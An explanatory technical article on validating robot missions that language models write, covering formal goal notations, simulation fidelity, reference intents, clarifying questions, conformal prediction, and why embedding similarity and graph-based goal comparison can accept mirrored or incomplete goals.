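# Validating robot missions written by language models: testing in simulation whether behaviour matches human intent

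## From a person's request to a robot's behaviour

A robot mission is a structured description of a task that a robot can act on, such as a goal, a plan or a program. Engineers have traditionally written missions by hand, in notations that take some training to use. Language models can now write them from ordinary sentences, such as a request to tidy a table. Validating a mission means checking whether it makes the robot do what the person wanted. Developers usually do this first in simulation, a computer model of the robot and its surroundings, where a bad mission can't damage the real robot or anything around it.

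A mission can run from start to finish without error and still do the wrong thing, so watching for crashes is not enough. In *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, a dissertation on robots whose behaviour people can check, Quartey (2026) notes that an instruction may be misstated when it is translated from language into logic, so a plan can satisfy its formal specification and still not match the instruction. Meaning can also be lost or changed at several other steps between the person and the robot.

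### One request, link by link

*From Language to Drives* (Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro, 2026) describes a system that chains three language models. In the simplest of its three tests, a table holds a red apple and a green apple, and the person's purpose is to have the red one on the right half and the green one on the left.

The person first has to put the purpose into words, and people leave things out. "Arrange the apples by colour" omits which side each colour goes on. "Place the apples where they belong", which Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues wrote to imitate a non-expert's request, omits the colour as well. A model can recover the missing information only by guessing, looking at a picture or asking.

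The language model then restates the request in more detail. A good restatement names both apples, both sides and the boundary between them. The researchers' hand-written version puts the red apple at an x-position above 0.5 and the green apple below 0.5. If a poor restatement took "where they belong" to mean the fruit bowl, it would still read well, but the robot would clear the table.

The next step is to write the formal goal, a machine-checkable statement of the end state, in which "right" must become a direction along an axis. Quartey notes that "left of" can refer to the observer's viewpoint or to an object's own orientation, so comparing two coordinates is meaningless until someone fixes the frame of reference. If the person sits across the table from the robot and the model uses the robot's right, the inequalities will be well formed, but the robot will put each apple on the wrong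 side.

A planner, or the language model itself, turns the goal into a plan. The plan can be wrong even if the goal is correct. For example, a plan might tell a robot with one gripper to pick up the red apple and then the green one, without first putting down the red one.

The simulator executes the plan on a modelled table. Real apples roll, but simulated apples may have flat undersides, or so much friction that they stay wherever the gripper releases them. The run then succeeds, with both apples in place, because of how the apples were modelled.

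When the mission runs on the physical robot, the apples have their true shape, the light in the room changes, and the camera may mistake a reddish patch on the green apple for the red apple. The gripper may also close without grasping an apple. As Quartey notes of a similar task with a book, a command to close the gripper is not sufficient evidence that the robot is holding anything.

Errors near the person's end of this chain tend to be harder to notice. Any recording will show a dropped apple, but a misread request can still lead to smooth and competent behaviour, because every later stage builds on the misreading without adding errors of its own.

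### Verification and validation

Verification checks whether the mission meets its specification, a formal statement of what any acceptable execution must satisfy, while validation checks whether the specification is what the person wanted. In the mirrored table example, the mission passes verification but fails validation. The goal is to have the red apple on the robot's right, and the plan puts it there, but the person is looking from the other side and sees the apples the wrong way round.

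Proving a plan correct does not guarantee that the robot will do what the person intended. Some methods construct a plan so that it must satisfy its specification (correct by construction), and others search a model's possible executions for violations (model checking). Quartey describes a correct-by-construction plan as correct relative to the specification, the grounding (the link from words to particular objects and places) and the model of what each action does. If any of these is wrong, the robot can misbehave even though the proof holds.

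A description can also add demands the person never made. The hand-written apple description in Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues has the robot move the red apple first and then the green one, although the request to "arrange the apples by colour" doesn't require that order. A robot that moved the green apple first would violate a specification copied from the description, even though most people would be content with the result. Validation therefore has to look for added demands as well as missing ones.

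Three claims about a mission need separate evidence: that it executes, that it meets its specification, and that it does what the person meant. Simulation provides the most direct evidence for the first, and can provide evidence for the other two only through conditions that someone has written down. Suppose a tester counts a run as successful when the red apple's x-position is above 0.5 and the green apple's is below 0.5. The test can pass even if the red apple has rolled off the right-hand edge of the table onto the floor, the gripper is still holding it in the air, or the arm has knocked a glass off the table. The simulator may well have computed the glass's fall in detail, but the results do not include it because nobody wrote a test for it.

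If the language model that misread the request also writes the test's success condition, the same misreading can enter both the mission and the test, and the robot passes despite doing the wrong thing. Testers therefore need to judge the model's output against a reference intent, which is a written record of what the person meant, made independently of the model.

### The forms a mission takes

Language models write missions in several notations, which differ in how much of the person's aim they leave open to inspection.

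The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) is the standard notation of automated planning. One file describes the kinds of action available and another lists the objects, the initial facts and the goal, so the same actions serve many tasks. A goal for the apples reads:

```
(:goal (and (on-right red-apple)
            (on-left green-apple)))
```

This describes an end state and leaves the route to a planner. Linear temporal logic (LTL) can also constrain the route. It has operators for "eventually" (F), "always" (G), "at the next step" (X) and "until" (U):

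```
F (red_right & green_left)
(!green_left) U red_right
```

The upper formula requires a moment at which both apples are in place. The lower one requires the green apple to stay off the left side until the red apple is on the right. Small differences in such formulas matter. If the green apple starts on the left and the red apple is not yet on the right, no behaviour can satisfy the lower formula, even though one apple is already in place. Quartey gives a similar example of a robot that should visit a kitchen and then a fridge. The natural-looking formula, "eventually the kitchen, and from then on eventually the fridge", does not rule out an earlier trip to the fridge. LTL also specifies the order of events but not their timing, so "eventually" sets no deadline in seconds.

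A behaviour tree organises conditions and actions into branches:

```
Sequence( Fallback(red on right?,  move red right),
          Fallback(green on left?, move green left) )
```

A sequence node runs its children in order and stops if one fails, while a fallback node also runs them in order but stops when one succeeds. The robot therefore checks whether the red apple is already on the right and moves it only if it is not. The control software goes through the tree repeatedly, so if somebody pushes the apple back during the run, the robot finds the condition false on the next pass and moves the apple again.

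A drive function turns the goal into a number, computed from the robot's perceptions, that should be zero when the robot has met the goal and should grow with distance from it. Given the hand-written apple description, the system of Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues produced these two drives for placing the apples:

```
drive_red   = max(0, 0.5 - x_red)
drive_green = max(0, x_green - 0.5)
```

The red apple's drive is 0.3 when the apple is at x = 0.2 and falls to zero as it reaches the midline at x = 0.5. The written description requires a position strictly above 0.5, so an apple exactly on the line satisfies the drive but not the description. The system also produced two drives for grasping, each zero when the gripper holds an object and the hand shares the apple's x and y coordinates. The goals for the four drives have weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, increasing in the intended order of the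 steps. The four drives cannot all be zero at once because one hand cannot be at both apples, so anyone judging the final state has to decide which drives still count. A reward function, the usual input to reinforcement learning, works in the opposite direction from a drive, assigning higher numbers to better outcomes, and the robot learns by trial and error to obtain them.

Finally, the model may write an ordinary program that calls the robot's perception and control routines:

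```
pick(find("red apple"));   place(x=0.75, y=0.5)
pick(find("green apple")); place(x=0.25, y=0.5)
```

The program lists steps but not their purpose. A reader can guess that 0.75 means "the right half", but a checker has nothing to compare with the request until someone supplies a goal. Behaviour trees have this weakness only in part, because their conditions show some of the goal. Quartey argues more generally that the learned model's type of output (motor commands, a choice of skills, code or formal requirements) determines which decisions can be examined separately. For validation, this is a reason to prefer an explicit goal where the task allows one, even if a program would run just as well.

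### What a simulator computes

The simplest simulators keep a list of facts. A state might contain "red apple on table", "hand near red apple" and "hand empty". Each action has preconditions, facts it adds and facts it deletes, and the simulator applies one rule:

new state = (old state − deleted facts) ∪ added facts

Picking up the red apple requires the three facts above, adds "holding red apple" and deletes "red apple on table" and "hand empty". Simulating these changes catches the plan that leaves out putting down the first apple, because "hand empty" is false at the second pick. It cannot show an apple slipping from the hand, since every applicable action has its listed effects. Symbolic planners also usually treat any fact absent from the list as false, so a glass that nobody listed is not on the table in the simulation.

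A rigid-body physics engine, such as MuJoCo, stores the position, orientation and velocity of each body and joint. It advances time in steps of perhaps a few milliseconds. At each step it calculates which bodies touch, combines gravity and motor torques with friction and the contact forces that keep solid objects from passing through one another, and updates the velocities and positions. This allows the simulated apple to roll or slip out of the gripper. The engine needs a mass, a shape and a friction coefficient for every object, which someone has measured or guessed. It also assumes that objects don't deform, which is reasonable for an apple but wrong for a towel.

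Learned video models have no list of bodies. Developers train them on recordings, and the model then takes recent camera images and a proposed action and generates the images likely to follow. Such models can represent materials that are laborious to model by hand. But the red apple is now a patch of pixels, with no variable holding its x-position, and it may change size or fail to reappear after the arm passes in front of it. A person or another program has to determine from the images where the apple ended up. In a discussion of scene models, Quartey cautions that agreement with a generated image is different from agreement with a physical sensor.

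The right level of detail depends on the question. In Quartey's example of a door, a task planner may need only whether the door becomes open, a motion planner needs the resulting geometry, and a controller may need velocities and contact forces. A tester can use a list of facts to check whether the model swapped left and right, if the list specifies whose left is meant. This check takes a fraction of a second and doesn't require simulating physics.

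### When the person and the robot pick out the same states

In *A Formalisation of the Purpose Framework*, Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024) define what makes a mission right, whatever notation it is written in. They wrote the definition for open-ended learning robots, which set their own goals and practise skills without an assigned task. These robots therefore have the most room to drift away from what people want.

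The framework has three levels. At the human level, a person has a purpose that does not depend on a particular place, such as "sorting fruits into different containers". In a given domain (an environment and the robot's body), the purpose becomes a more specific human goal. In one kitchen, the goal may be to put bananas in a basket and pineapples in a crate, and in another, to put apples in a pot and pears on a plate.

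The robot level repeats this structure. The robot has purposes of its own. Baldassarre and colleagues use "needs" for the purposes that designers build in, such as keeping the battery charged, and "missions" for those the robot acquires during operation, chiefly from people. This use of "mission" is narrower than the common one, which covers any structured task. Both needs and missions become robot goals within a domain.

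The third level is the domain itself, with its possible states. Each goal, human or robot, corresponds to a set of these states. Somewhat simplified, the formal definition for a domain d comes to this:

- G_person(d) is the set of states in d which, as the person observes them, fulfil the person's purpose.
- G_robot(d) is the set of states in d which, as the robot observes them, fulfil the robot's purpose.

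The three corners of the alignment triangle are the person's purpose, the robot's internal representation, and the states they both pick out. Triangular alignment holds when the purpose and the representation pick out the same set of states. If the person's and robot's purposes are aligned, the two sets should also match in other domains.

Because the comparison is between states of the world, it catches failures that a comparison of sentences would miss. Suppose the robot's camera records only shades of grey, and the two apples look alike in its images. The correct arrangement and its mirror image then produce the same observation, so the robot's set contains both, while the person's contains only the correct one. Rewording the mission can't fix this. The label "object2", which the hand-written apple description attaches to the red apple, can cause another such failure. A robot that has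 stored "object2 goes to the right" behaves correctly on the first table. On another table, where object2 is a green apple, the two sets differ, so even a hundred good runs on the first table would not show that the robot behaves as intended on others.

The framework also distinguishes two kinds of request. In the first, the person needs only one suitable end state, such as any layout with red on the right and green on the left, provided that the robot reaches it with a competence above some threshold. In the second, the person wants the robot to be able to reach every suitable state, or as many as possible, in order to choose among them later. A few successful runs can give some evidence that the robot meets the first kind of request, but little evidence that it meets the second.

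Baldassarre and colleagues divide the problem into four parts: matching the robot's purposes to human ones, arbitrating between competing purposes, turning purposes into goals for a particular domain, and acquiring the skill to reach those goals. Their hypothetical scenario shows why arbitration needs separate attention. A user gives a robot the mission of being near a smiling person during the day, with priority 10, while its built-in need to recharge has priority 2. The robot adds up its utilities weighted by priority, visits people all day and risks running its battery flat. At night it also passes close to someone asleep. The user then lowers the mission's priority to 5 and attaches a negative utility to night visits, after which the robot recharges when it has to and stays away from sleeping people. The original mission described something the user did want, so a check of its wording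 against the request could easily have missed its two faults, which were its priority relative to recharging and the lack of any restriction on night visits.

The framework has two limits as a standard for testing. It focuses on end states and leaves out objectives that involve maintaining a condition or carrying on a process, so a requirement such as "red first, then green" needs something like LTL to express it. It also assumes an outside observer who can see the person's purpose, the robot's controller and the domain. A tester can inspect the controller and the simulated table, but has to find out from the person which states are acceptable.

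## Establishing what the person meant

A tester questions the person to learn which states are acceptable and writes the answers down as a reference intent before anyone looks at the model's output. A tester who has read a fluent mission first may well adopt its meaning of "right", and the reference then repeats the model's mistake.

### Writing the reference intent

Suppose the person sits opposite the robot, a glass stands on the table, and the request is "Place the apples where they belong". A reference intent might read:

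```
End state:   red apple on the right half, green apple on the left half,
             both resting on the table, gripper empty
Viewpoint:   right and left as the person sees them
Order:       none required
Must not:    move the glass, drop an apple
Also fine:   any position within the correct half
Ask if:      nothing yet shows which side each colour goes on
Refuse if:   an apple is out of the robot's reach
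```

Most of these lines cover things the request leaves out. People rarely think to mention the glass, and a general question such as "anything else?" is unlikely to bring it up. It works better to show the person a few concrete outcomes, such as the mirror-image layout, an apple on the midline or a glass pushed aside, and ask which would be acceptable. The line on order is there to prevent the opposite problem, a reference stricter than the person intended.

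The "ask" line needs care, because needless questions and silent guesses are both faults. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 pairs of kitchen requests, each with an ambiguous and a clear version. It defines an instruction as ambiguous if, in the given surroundings, at least one step of the plan leaves several choices open and a wrong choice may have undesirable consequences. It sorts the ambiguous requests by what the robot should do about them. If a ceramic mug and a glass mug are on the counter, "pour it into a mug" leaves a preference open, and the robot should ask. It should not ask whether to wash the vegetables for a salad, because people take that for granted and anyone who wants them unwashed has to say so. Ivanova and colleagues are more tolerant of obvious questions when a mistake could hurt someone.

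Whether a clarifying question is necessary also depends on the scene. *SG-CoT* (2026) notes that "Pick up the cup" is ambiguous when there are several cups or none. A reference intent therefore applies only to a request in a particular scene, and a tester who adds a second cup to the simulated kitchen has to revise the intent.

Zuzuárregui and Carpin (2026), in *As You Wish*, report a case that belongs on the "refuse" line. Their system uses language models to write missions for farm robots. They gathered about 50 example missions from two farms. One farmer asked for a 300-foot row of seeds in a field that measured roughly 285 by 275 feet. The language model had these dimensions but wrote a mission that would have taken the robot out of the field. The farmer had overestimated the length, so the right response was to plant nothing until the farmer had agreed to a shorter row. The published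 results list a mission with a 300-foot row as successful in all five attempts. If that is the same request, the test of success did not check whether the robot stayed in the field.

### One request, three references

Another request to the same system contained the words "take 2 CO2 readings of two trees next to each other". Zuzuárregui and Carpin point out three ways to read it:

| Interpretation | Total readings | Where the robot takes them |
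|---|---|---|
| Two readings between the trees | 2 | both at one spot between the trees |
| Two readings of each tree | 4 | two at each tree |
| One reading of each tree | 2 | one at each tree |

Each interpretation is a legitimate reference. A farmer who distrusts the sensor may want every measurement repeated, while one comparing trees may need a single reading of each. A loose success condition will not distinguish between the interpretations. A test that counts two readings somewhere near a pair of neighbouring trees accepts the first and third, and a test that requires at least one reading at each tree accepts the second and third.

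In this case, a language model acting as arbiter rejected one interpretation, and the model that had produced it tried another. Nobody asked the farmer, so the exchange could show only which interpretation the arbiter preferred. A tester should ask the farmer if possible, and otherwise keep all three references and report the results against each.

The request also leaves open which two trees to measure, but this may not matter. If any neighbouring pair will do, the reference should accept them all. The tester has to distinguish latitude, where several outcomes would satisfy the person, from ambiguity, where the person has one outcome in mind but the words don't identify it. Collections of test requests don't always cover both. Every ambiguous task in AmbiK has a single intended interpretation, so it contains no requests like "Bring me something sweet".

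### Asking the person through a language model

Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues use a fairly small language model, Phi4:14b, to question the person. The model receives the person's words and a description of the robot, its surroundings and the range of values its sensors can return. It restates the purpose as a paragraph or asks for missing details until the person agrees that the paragraph is right. If the robot can't do the job, the model is supposed to return a fixed message saying so. The person may also supply a picture of the desired outcome, which a second model, GPT-4o, describes.

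Another instance of phi4:14b then divides the agreed paragraph into weighted end states, and GPT-4.1 writes a drive function for each. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues tested the dialogue separately. An expert checked the output of the two later stages by hand.

The dialogue test used three purposes: arranging apples by colour, sorting cylinders by colour into baskets, and stacking cylinders in the centre of the table with the largest at the bottom. For each purpose, the researchers wrote 15 vague requests of the kind a non-expert might make and prepared three pictures of the intended result. They ran every request under four conditions, with or without a picture and with or without answers from a person. They then used the sentence encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2 to score how similar the final paragraph was to a hand-written reference.

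The original requests scored between 0.4 and 0.6. When the model interpreted a request without human help, adding a picture raised the score, and the increase was statistically significant for the apples and the basket task but not for stacking. Human answers raised the scores more, to high and stable values for all three purposes, with or without a picture. (Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues plot these final scores but don't give the numbers.) In the dialogues, the pictures mainly saved time. The person and the model needed an average of 3 rounds with a picture and 4.5 without one, and some text-only dialogues took as many as 11.

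The basket task shows why answers mattered so much. Its reference puts the red cylinder in the green basket and the blue cylinder in the yellow one. A model couldn't work out that arrangement from "Sort the cylinders on the table" and general knowledge, so it has to see a picture or ask. The reference also lists each reach, grasp and release. A paragraph that gave only the two correct destinations would express the purpose just as well, but might score lower because it shares fewer words with the reference.

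The person who confirms the final paragraph also helped to shape it. The model's questions may have suggested options they had not considered, and after several rounds it is tempting to approve any paragraph that sounds sensible. Their confirmation is good evidence that they don't object to the wording, but weaker evidence that it matches what they wanted at the start. If the person answering the model's questions has also read the reference, they may repeat its phrases, which could raise the paragraph's score simply because the wording is similar.

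Testers can reduce these problems by recording the reference before the dialogue begins and having someone else compare the two. Some differences will be real changes of mind, because a good question can show people that they want something else. The tester should then write a second, dated reference and leave the first unchanged.

### Cosine similarity as a measure of intent

A sentence encoder turns a text into an embedding, a list of a few hundred numbers or more. The score in the alignment test is the cosine of the angle between two such lists, a and b:

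cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The cosine can range from −1 to 1. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues describe 1 as identical meaning, 0 as no relation and −1 as opposite meaning.

The apple reference, which has nearly 60 words, can provide a simple test of that description. Swapping "left" with "right", and the two inequality signs with each other, makes the text describe the mirror-image layout while keeping the same words and symbols, each used the same number of times. An encoder that averaged the vectors of individual words would give the two texts identical embeddings, with a cosine of exactly 1. All-MiniLM-L6-v2 takes account of word order, so its score should be lower, but anyone relying on it should first measure how much lower. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues report no such check.

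Research on negation suggests that embedding similarity may not reliably show whether two sentences mean the same thing. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its negation. One widely used encoder scored the paraphrase 0.82 and the negation 0.94, and none of the nine encoders in this comparison scored the paraphrase higher. Cao then repeated the comparison on a large set of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, where 1 means equivalent. The first sentence was closer to its negation than to its partner in about 52% of pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, and in nearly a quarter of pairs rated above 0.8. The negated sentences all scored between 0.6 and 1, far from the −1 that opposite meaning would suggest.

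Similarity scores can be even less sensitive to a small change in a long text, because most of the text stays the same. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example of two long sentences about research grants that differ only in the words "very well". Their similarity was 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98. A robot instruction with a "do not" in the middle has much the same form.

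Evidence on swapped roles, which are closer to the apple case, is older. *Assessing Composition in Sentence Vector Representations* (2018) tested whether a classifier could tell from an embedding who did what to whom. One encoder performed at chance and three others reached only 62 to 63%, although the encoders generally did better on negation. Encoders have changed a great deal since, so these results are weak evidence about current ones. *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) provides a way to test current encoders on swapped roles. It turns a sentence such as "The snake bites the tiger" into "The tiger bites the snake" and checks whether an encoder places the original nearer to a true paraphrase than to the altered sentence.

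A tester could do the same with the apple reference, a free paraphrase ("red on my right, green on my left") and the mirrored text. If the mirrored text scores higher than the paraphrase, the tester can't use the score to decide whether the robot has understood. The score may still show that a dialogue has filled in missing detail, which probably explains much of the rise from 0.4–0.6.

As with triangular alignment, comparing the states that two descriptions accept is more reliable. If we ignore exact positions, the apples can lie in four ways: red right and green left, the reverse, both on the right, or both on the left. The reference accepts only the first and the mirrored text only the second, so no layout satisfies both. This check takes a minute by hand and works even when the two descriptions share almost no words.

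### Disagreement among repeated generations

Comparing several of the model's answers to a vague request often reveals the vagueness. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues found that a well-specified purpose led to essentially the same valid drives on every run, while an ambiguous one often led to different sets, some of them invalid. They suggest resuming the dialogue with the person when the runs disagree. Taking a majority vote over the generated versions would discard this evidence of ambiguity.

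*CLARA* (Park, Lim and colleagues, 2023) had already built a method on this idea. The method generates the robot's next action 15 times, each time changing the worked examples in the prompt and the order of the listed objects. It then turns the key words of each answer into vectors and averages the distances between all pairs. In the paper's illustration, a robot told to "pick a block" chooses yellow, red and blue in three attempts. The distances between these words are 2.5, 1.7 and 2.3, which average about 2.2.

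If the average is above a threshold, the system treats the command as unclear and asks the language model whether the robot could carry out such a task at all. If the answer is no, the system labels the command infeasible. Otherwise, it labels the command ambiguous and asks the person a question. Park and colleagues set the threshold at the 80th percentile of the scores for commands known to be clear, so about one in five clear commands will exceed it if new commands resemble the old ones. The threshold does not limit how many ambiguous commands fall below it, so CLARA offers no statistical guarantee that the robot will do what the person meant.

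The researchers tested the method on their own collection of about 5,200 commands, written largely by a language model and checked by people. With OpenAI's InstructGPT, it assigned the right label (clear, ambiguous or infeasible) 71% of the time, compared with 53% for the better of two earlier approaches. But it was only slightly better at separating clear commands from unclear ones than a standard measure based on the model's word probabilities (0.870 against 0.867, where 0.5 is chance). Its practical advantage on that task is that it also works when those probabilities aren't available.

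Agreement between generations is weaker evidence than disagreement, because they all come from the same model and may share the same guess. Park and colleagues had labelled "Cook something delicious for me" ambiguous, but the system classed it as clear. The model settled on bacon, then on heating it and adding bread, with so little variation that every step stayed below the threshold. The distance measure may also miss some disagreement. Words that appear in similar contexts, such as "left" and "right", tend to have similar vectors, so an even split between the two sides of the table could produce a modest score. Counting the distinct outcomes is safer in such cases.

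### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a method that aims to have a robot ask for help only as often as it must to reach a chosen success rate. A language model proposes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the system uses the probability of each answer letter as the model's confidence in that option.

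Language models are often confident and wrong, so KnowNo corrects for this by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases with known answers. It needs N such cases, drawn from the same kinds of situation that the robot will meet. For each case i it computes a score:

κᵢ = 1 − (the model's confidence in the correct option)

A high score means the model had little confidence in the right answer. For a tolerated error rate ε, the method sorts the scores in ascending order and takes the score q at position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a new request, the prediction set contains every option to which the model assigns a confidence of at least 1 − q. If the set contains one option, the robot acts, and if it contains more, the robot asks the person.

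With 400 cases and an error rate of 15%, q is the 341st score. Suppose it is 0.7, so that any option with a confidence of 0.3 or more enters the set. If the model gives 0.55 to putting the red apple on the right and 0.40 to putting it on the left, both qualify and the robot asks. If the model gives 0.90 to the right, the robot goes ahead.

The set will contain the correct option with a probability of at least 1 − ε, however poor the model's confidence estimates are. This probability is an average over the calibration cases and the new request, so it can be lower for an unlucky set of calibration cases. Ren and colleagues therefore tighten the threshold until the probability is at least 1 − ε for 99% of possible calibration sets. For missions with several steps, they score each sequence by the model's lowest confidence in any correct step, which extends the guarantee to the whole sequence.

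Going from "the set contains the right option" to "the robot completes the task" requires further assumptions. New situations must come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, the text given to the model must describe the relevant objects, the person must answer correctly, and the robot must be able to carry out the chosen step. The last assumption did not always hold in an office kitchen, where a physical robot moved objects between a counter, a drawer and several bins. With a target of 85%, the system chose a correct plan in 87% of trials but completed the task in only 76%.

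The robot also has to ask for help to meet the guarantee. In that kitchen it asked in 67% of trials, and the rate rose to 86% when Ren and colleagues ran the planning part with GPT-3.5, a weaker model for this purpose. Because the guarantee is an average, a robot could meet an 85% target overall while doing much worse on requests about left and right, so a tester who cares about those requests needs separate results for them.

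Calibration requires known answers, each of which serves as a small reference intent. Ren and colleagues took about an hour and a half to label 400 of them for single-step tasks and four hours for multi-step tasks. The labels must come from people's actual intentions, because a threshold calibrated on guesses guarantees agreement only with those guesses.

Later tests were less encouraging. Ivanova and colleagues ran KnowNo and two other conformal methods on AmbiK, with 100 examples for calibration and 800 for testing. The methods tended to ask either almost every time or almost never, whether or not the request was ambiguous. Prompting the model to label its own answer "certain" or "uncertain" captured the intended action more often than the conformal methods did in most cases. The paper's text and table give different figures for how often the conformal methods produced larger sets for the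 ambiguous version of a request than for the clear one, but the highest figure in the table is 44%. These results don't contradict the theorem, which covers how often the set contains the right answer. A robot that asked about everything would satisfy the theorem without distinguishing clear requests from ambiguous ones. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops the assumption that the robot can carry out every plan. Its system samples ten possible movements, predicts the result of each with a learned model, describes the results in words and asks a vision-language model which description fits the request, with "none of the above" always an option. If the prediction set contains one movement, the robot executes it. If it contains several options, the robot asks what the person meant, and if only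 "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to demonstrate a correction. Each time the robot makes this choice, the set is guaranteed to contain every correct option with at least the chosen probability, provided that the descriptions match what would really happen.

They also have the model list possible hidden intentions before it judges the movements. For "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole", the list should include a left-handed user, even if all ten movements go to the right. This brought coverage to the 85% target or above in simulation and on a physical robot, with fewer needless questions than the alternatives. Prompting the model to reason step by step often made it ask a question nearly every time. The final evaluation used only 40 requests per task, so the margins are uncertain.

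Clarifying questions don't help if the person answers them wrongly. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) criticises KnowNo for assuming that users always answer correctly, and proposes choosing questions that are easy to answer as well as informative. Even a sincere answer can mislead. If a robot asks "Left or right?", a person across the table may say "right" and mean their own right. "On your right or mine?" is about as short and removes the ambiguity.

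## Checking that the generated goal says what was asked

Once a tester has a reference intent, they next check the formal goal that the language model writes from the request. A tester can run five checks on a PDDL goal, from weakest to strongest: whether it parses, whether it uses only known objects and predicates, whether a planner can solve it, whether the resulting plan validates, and whether the goal is equivalent to a reference. A plainly wrong goal can pass any one of these checks.

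### Five checks and the wrong goals they let through

Suppose a red apple and a green apple start in a bowl, and the person wants the red one on the right half of the table and the green one on the left. The robot has one gripper. Its domain file, which describes the possible actions, has five predicates for stating facts: `in-bowl`, `on-left`, `on-right`, `holding` and `hand-empty`.

A parser checks only that the text is well-formed PDDL. It catches a missing bracket, but accepts this:

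```
(:goal (and (right-side red-apple) (on-left lime)))
```

The domain has no predicate `right-side`, and there is no lime on the table. A domain check compares every name with the domain file and the object list, so it rejects this goal. It also catches a predicate with the wrong number of arguments or an object of the wrong type. But it accepts a goal that puts one apple in two places:

```
(:goal (and (on-right red-apple) (on-left red-apple)))
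```

A planner looks for actions that lead from the initial state to the goal. It finds none here, because moving the apple to one side takes it off the other. However, it readily solves a goal that is already true:

```
(:goal (and (in-bowl red-apple) (in-bowl green-apple)))
```

The shortest plan for this goal has no actions, so an empty plan is worth flagging unless the robot really had nothing to do.

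A plan validator, such as the program VAL, replays the plan one action at a time. It checks that each action's preconditions hold and that the final state satisfies the goal. This can expose a bug in the planner or, if a language model wrote the plan, an attempt to pick up a second apple with the gripper already full. But the validator works from the generated goal. If the model forgot the green apple, the plan moves only the red one, and VAL confirms that it succeeds:

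```
(:goal (on-right red-apple))
```

Only the fifth check brings in the person's meaning, by comparing the generated goal with one that somebody wrote from the reference intent. It rejects the goal that left out the green apple. It can't reveal a misreading that the reference shares. Even with a correct reference, a common form of the check can accept the mirror image of what the person wanted:

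```
(:goal (and (on-left red-apple) (on-right green-apple)))
```

The reason lies in how programs compare planning problems.

### Comparing goals as graphs

Two correct goals can look different. One may list the facts in another order, call the apples `a1` and `a2`, or add that the gripper is empty. Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*, developed a comparison that allows for all three. They treat a goal g as a set of facts, which picks out every state s that contains them:

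S_g = {s : g ⊆ s}

Two problems with the same kinds of action are equivalent if a one-to-one renaming turns the initial state of one into the initial state of the other, and does the same for their sets of goal states.

To test this, the algorithm turns each problem into a graph. It makes a node for every object and every fact, labels each fact's node with its predicate, and draws an edge from the fact to each object it mentions. The fact `(on-right red-apple)` becomes an "on-right" node joined to one object node. Edge labels record the order of the objects, so that "a on b" differs from "b on a", and whether the fact belongs to the initial state or the goal. The problems match if the two graphs are isomorphic, meaning that their nodes can be paired so that all labels and edges agree.

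Before the final comparison, the algorithm adds to the goal any unstated fact that must hold in every goal state the robot can reach. If both apples are on the table and there is nothing else to hold, the gripper must be empty, so a goal that includes this fact is equivalent to one that omits it. If the robot could also pick up a glass, the two goals would differ, because the shorter one would allow the robot to finish with the glass in its gripper.

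Zuo and colleagues wrote separate rules for adding these facts in each of their three domains: Blocks World, in which a robotic hand stacks blocks; Gripper, in which a robot carries balls between rooms; and a simplified Floor Tile, in which robots paint tiles. Under one Gripper rule, which is close to the apple example, if the goal places every ball in a room, any gripper it doesn't mention must be free. They prove that the algorithm accepts two problems if and only if the problems are equivalent, and a comparison took about 12 milliseconds on a laptop. But a new robot domain needs new rules, and if one is missing, the check will reject some correct goals.

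The mirror image passes because the object nodes have no names. Both apples start in the bowl, so nothing in the initial state distinguishes them, and the algorithm can match the reference's red apple with the generated problem's green one. The two problems then agree. A planner treats `red-apple` only as a label, but adding colour facts such as `(red a1)` and `(green a2)` to the initial state would prevent the swap, as would starting the apples in different places. A robot tester can also forbid renaming, since each name in the simulator already refers to a particular apple.

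The algorithm has a looser mode for descriptions such as "make a tower of height 3", where any blocks will do. In this mode it compares the initial states and the goals separately, so a block may be paired with one block in the initial states and a different one in the goals. This would suit "put one apple on each side", but not a request in which colour matters.

When Zuo and colleagues applied the comparison to GPT-4o, 96.1% of its outputs parsed and 94.4% were solvable, but only 24.8% were correct, so nearly three-quarters of the solvable problems failed the comparison. Many of these failures involved types that the models declared for objects, although the Blocks World and Gripper files had none. Accuracy rose considerably when the researchers ignored types. These errors break the rules of the domain and are not misreadings of the request, so a strict domain check would catch them. The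 results date from 2024, and newer models do far better on the same kind of problem.

### Accepted problems and matching problems

*Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) combines the checks in one pipeline. A language model writes a complete problem from an English description and a domain file: the objects, the initial state, the goal and, where needed, a metric (a quantity to minimise or maximise). The pipeline parses the problem, checks it against the domain, runs a planner and validates the plan with VAL. A second call to a language model, the critic, then compares the problem with the description.

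The pipeline accepts a problem only if it passes every step. Otherwise it returns a list of faults to the model, which has up to three attempts in all. The references play no part in this loop, because a robot in use wouldn't have any. The researchers compare the problems with the references afterwards to see how many match.

Their main comparison is a structural match, which requires the same objects, initial facts, goal facts and metric after a consistent renaming. Unlike the Planetarium comparison, it doesn't add implied facts. It first tries the original names and then searches for other pairings, so it too would accept the mirrored apples.

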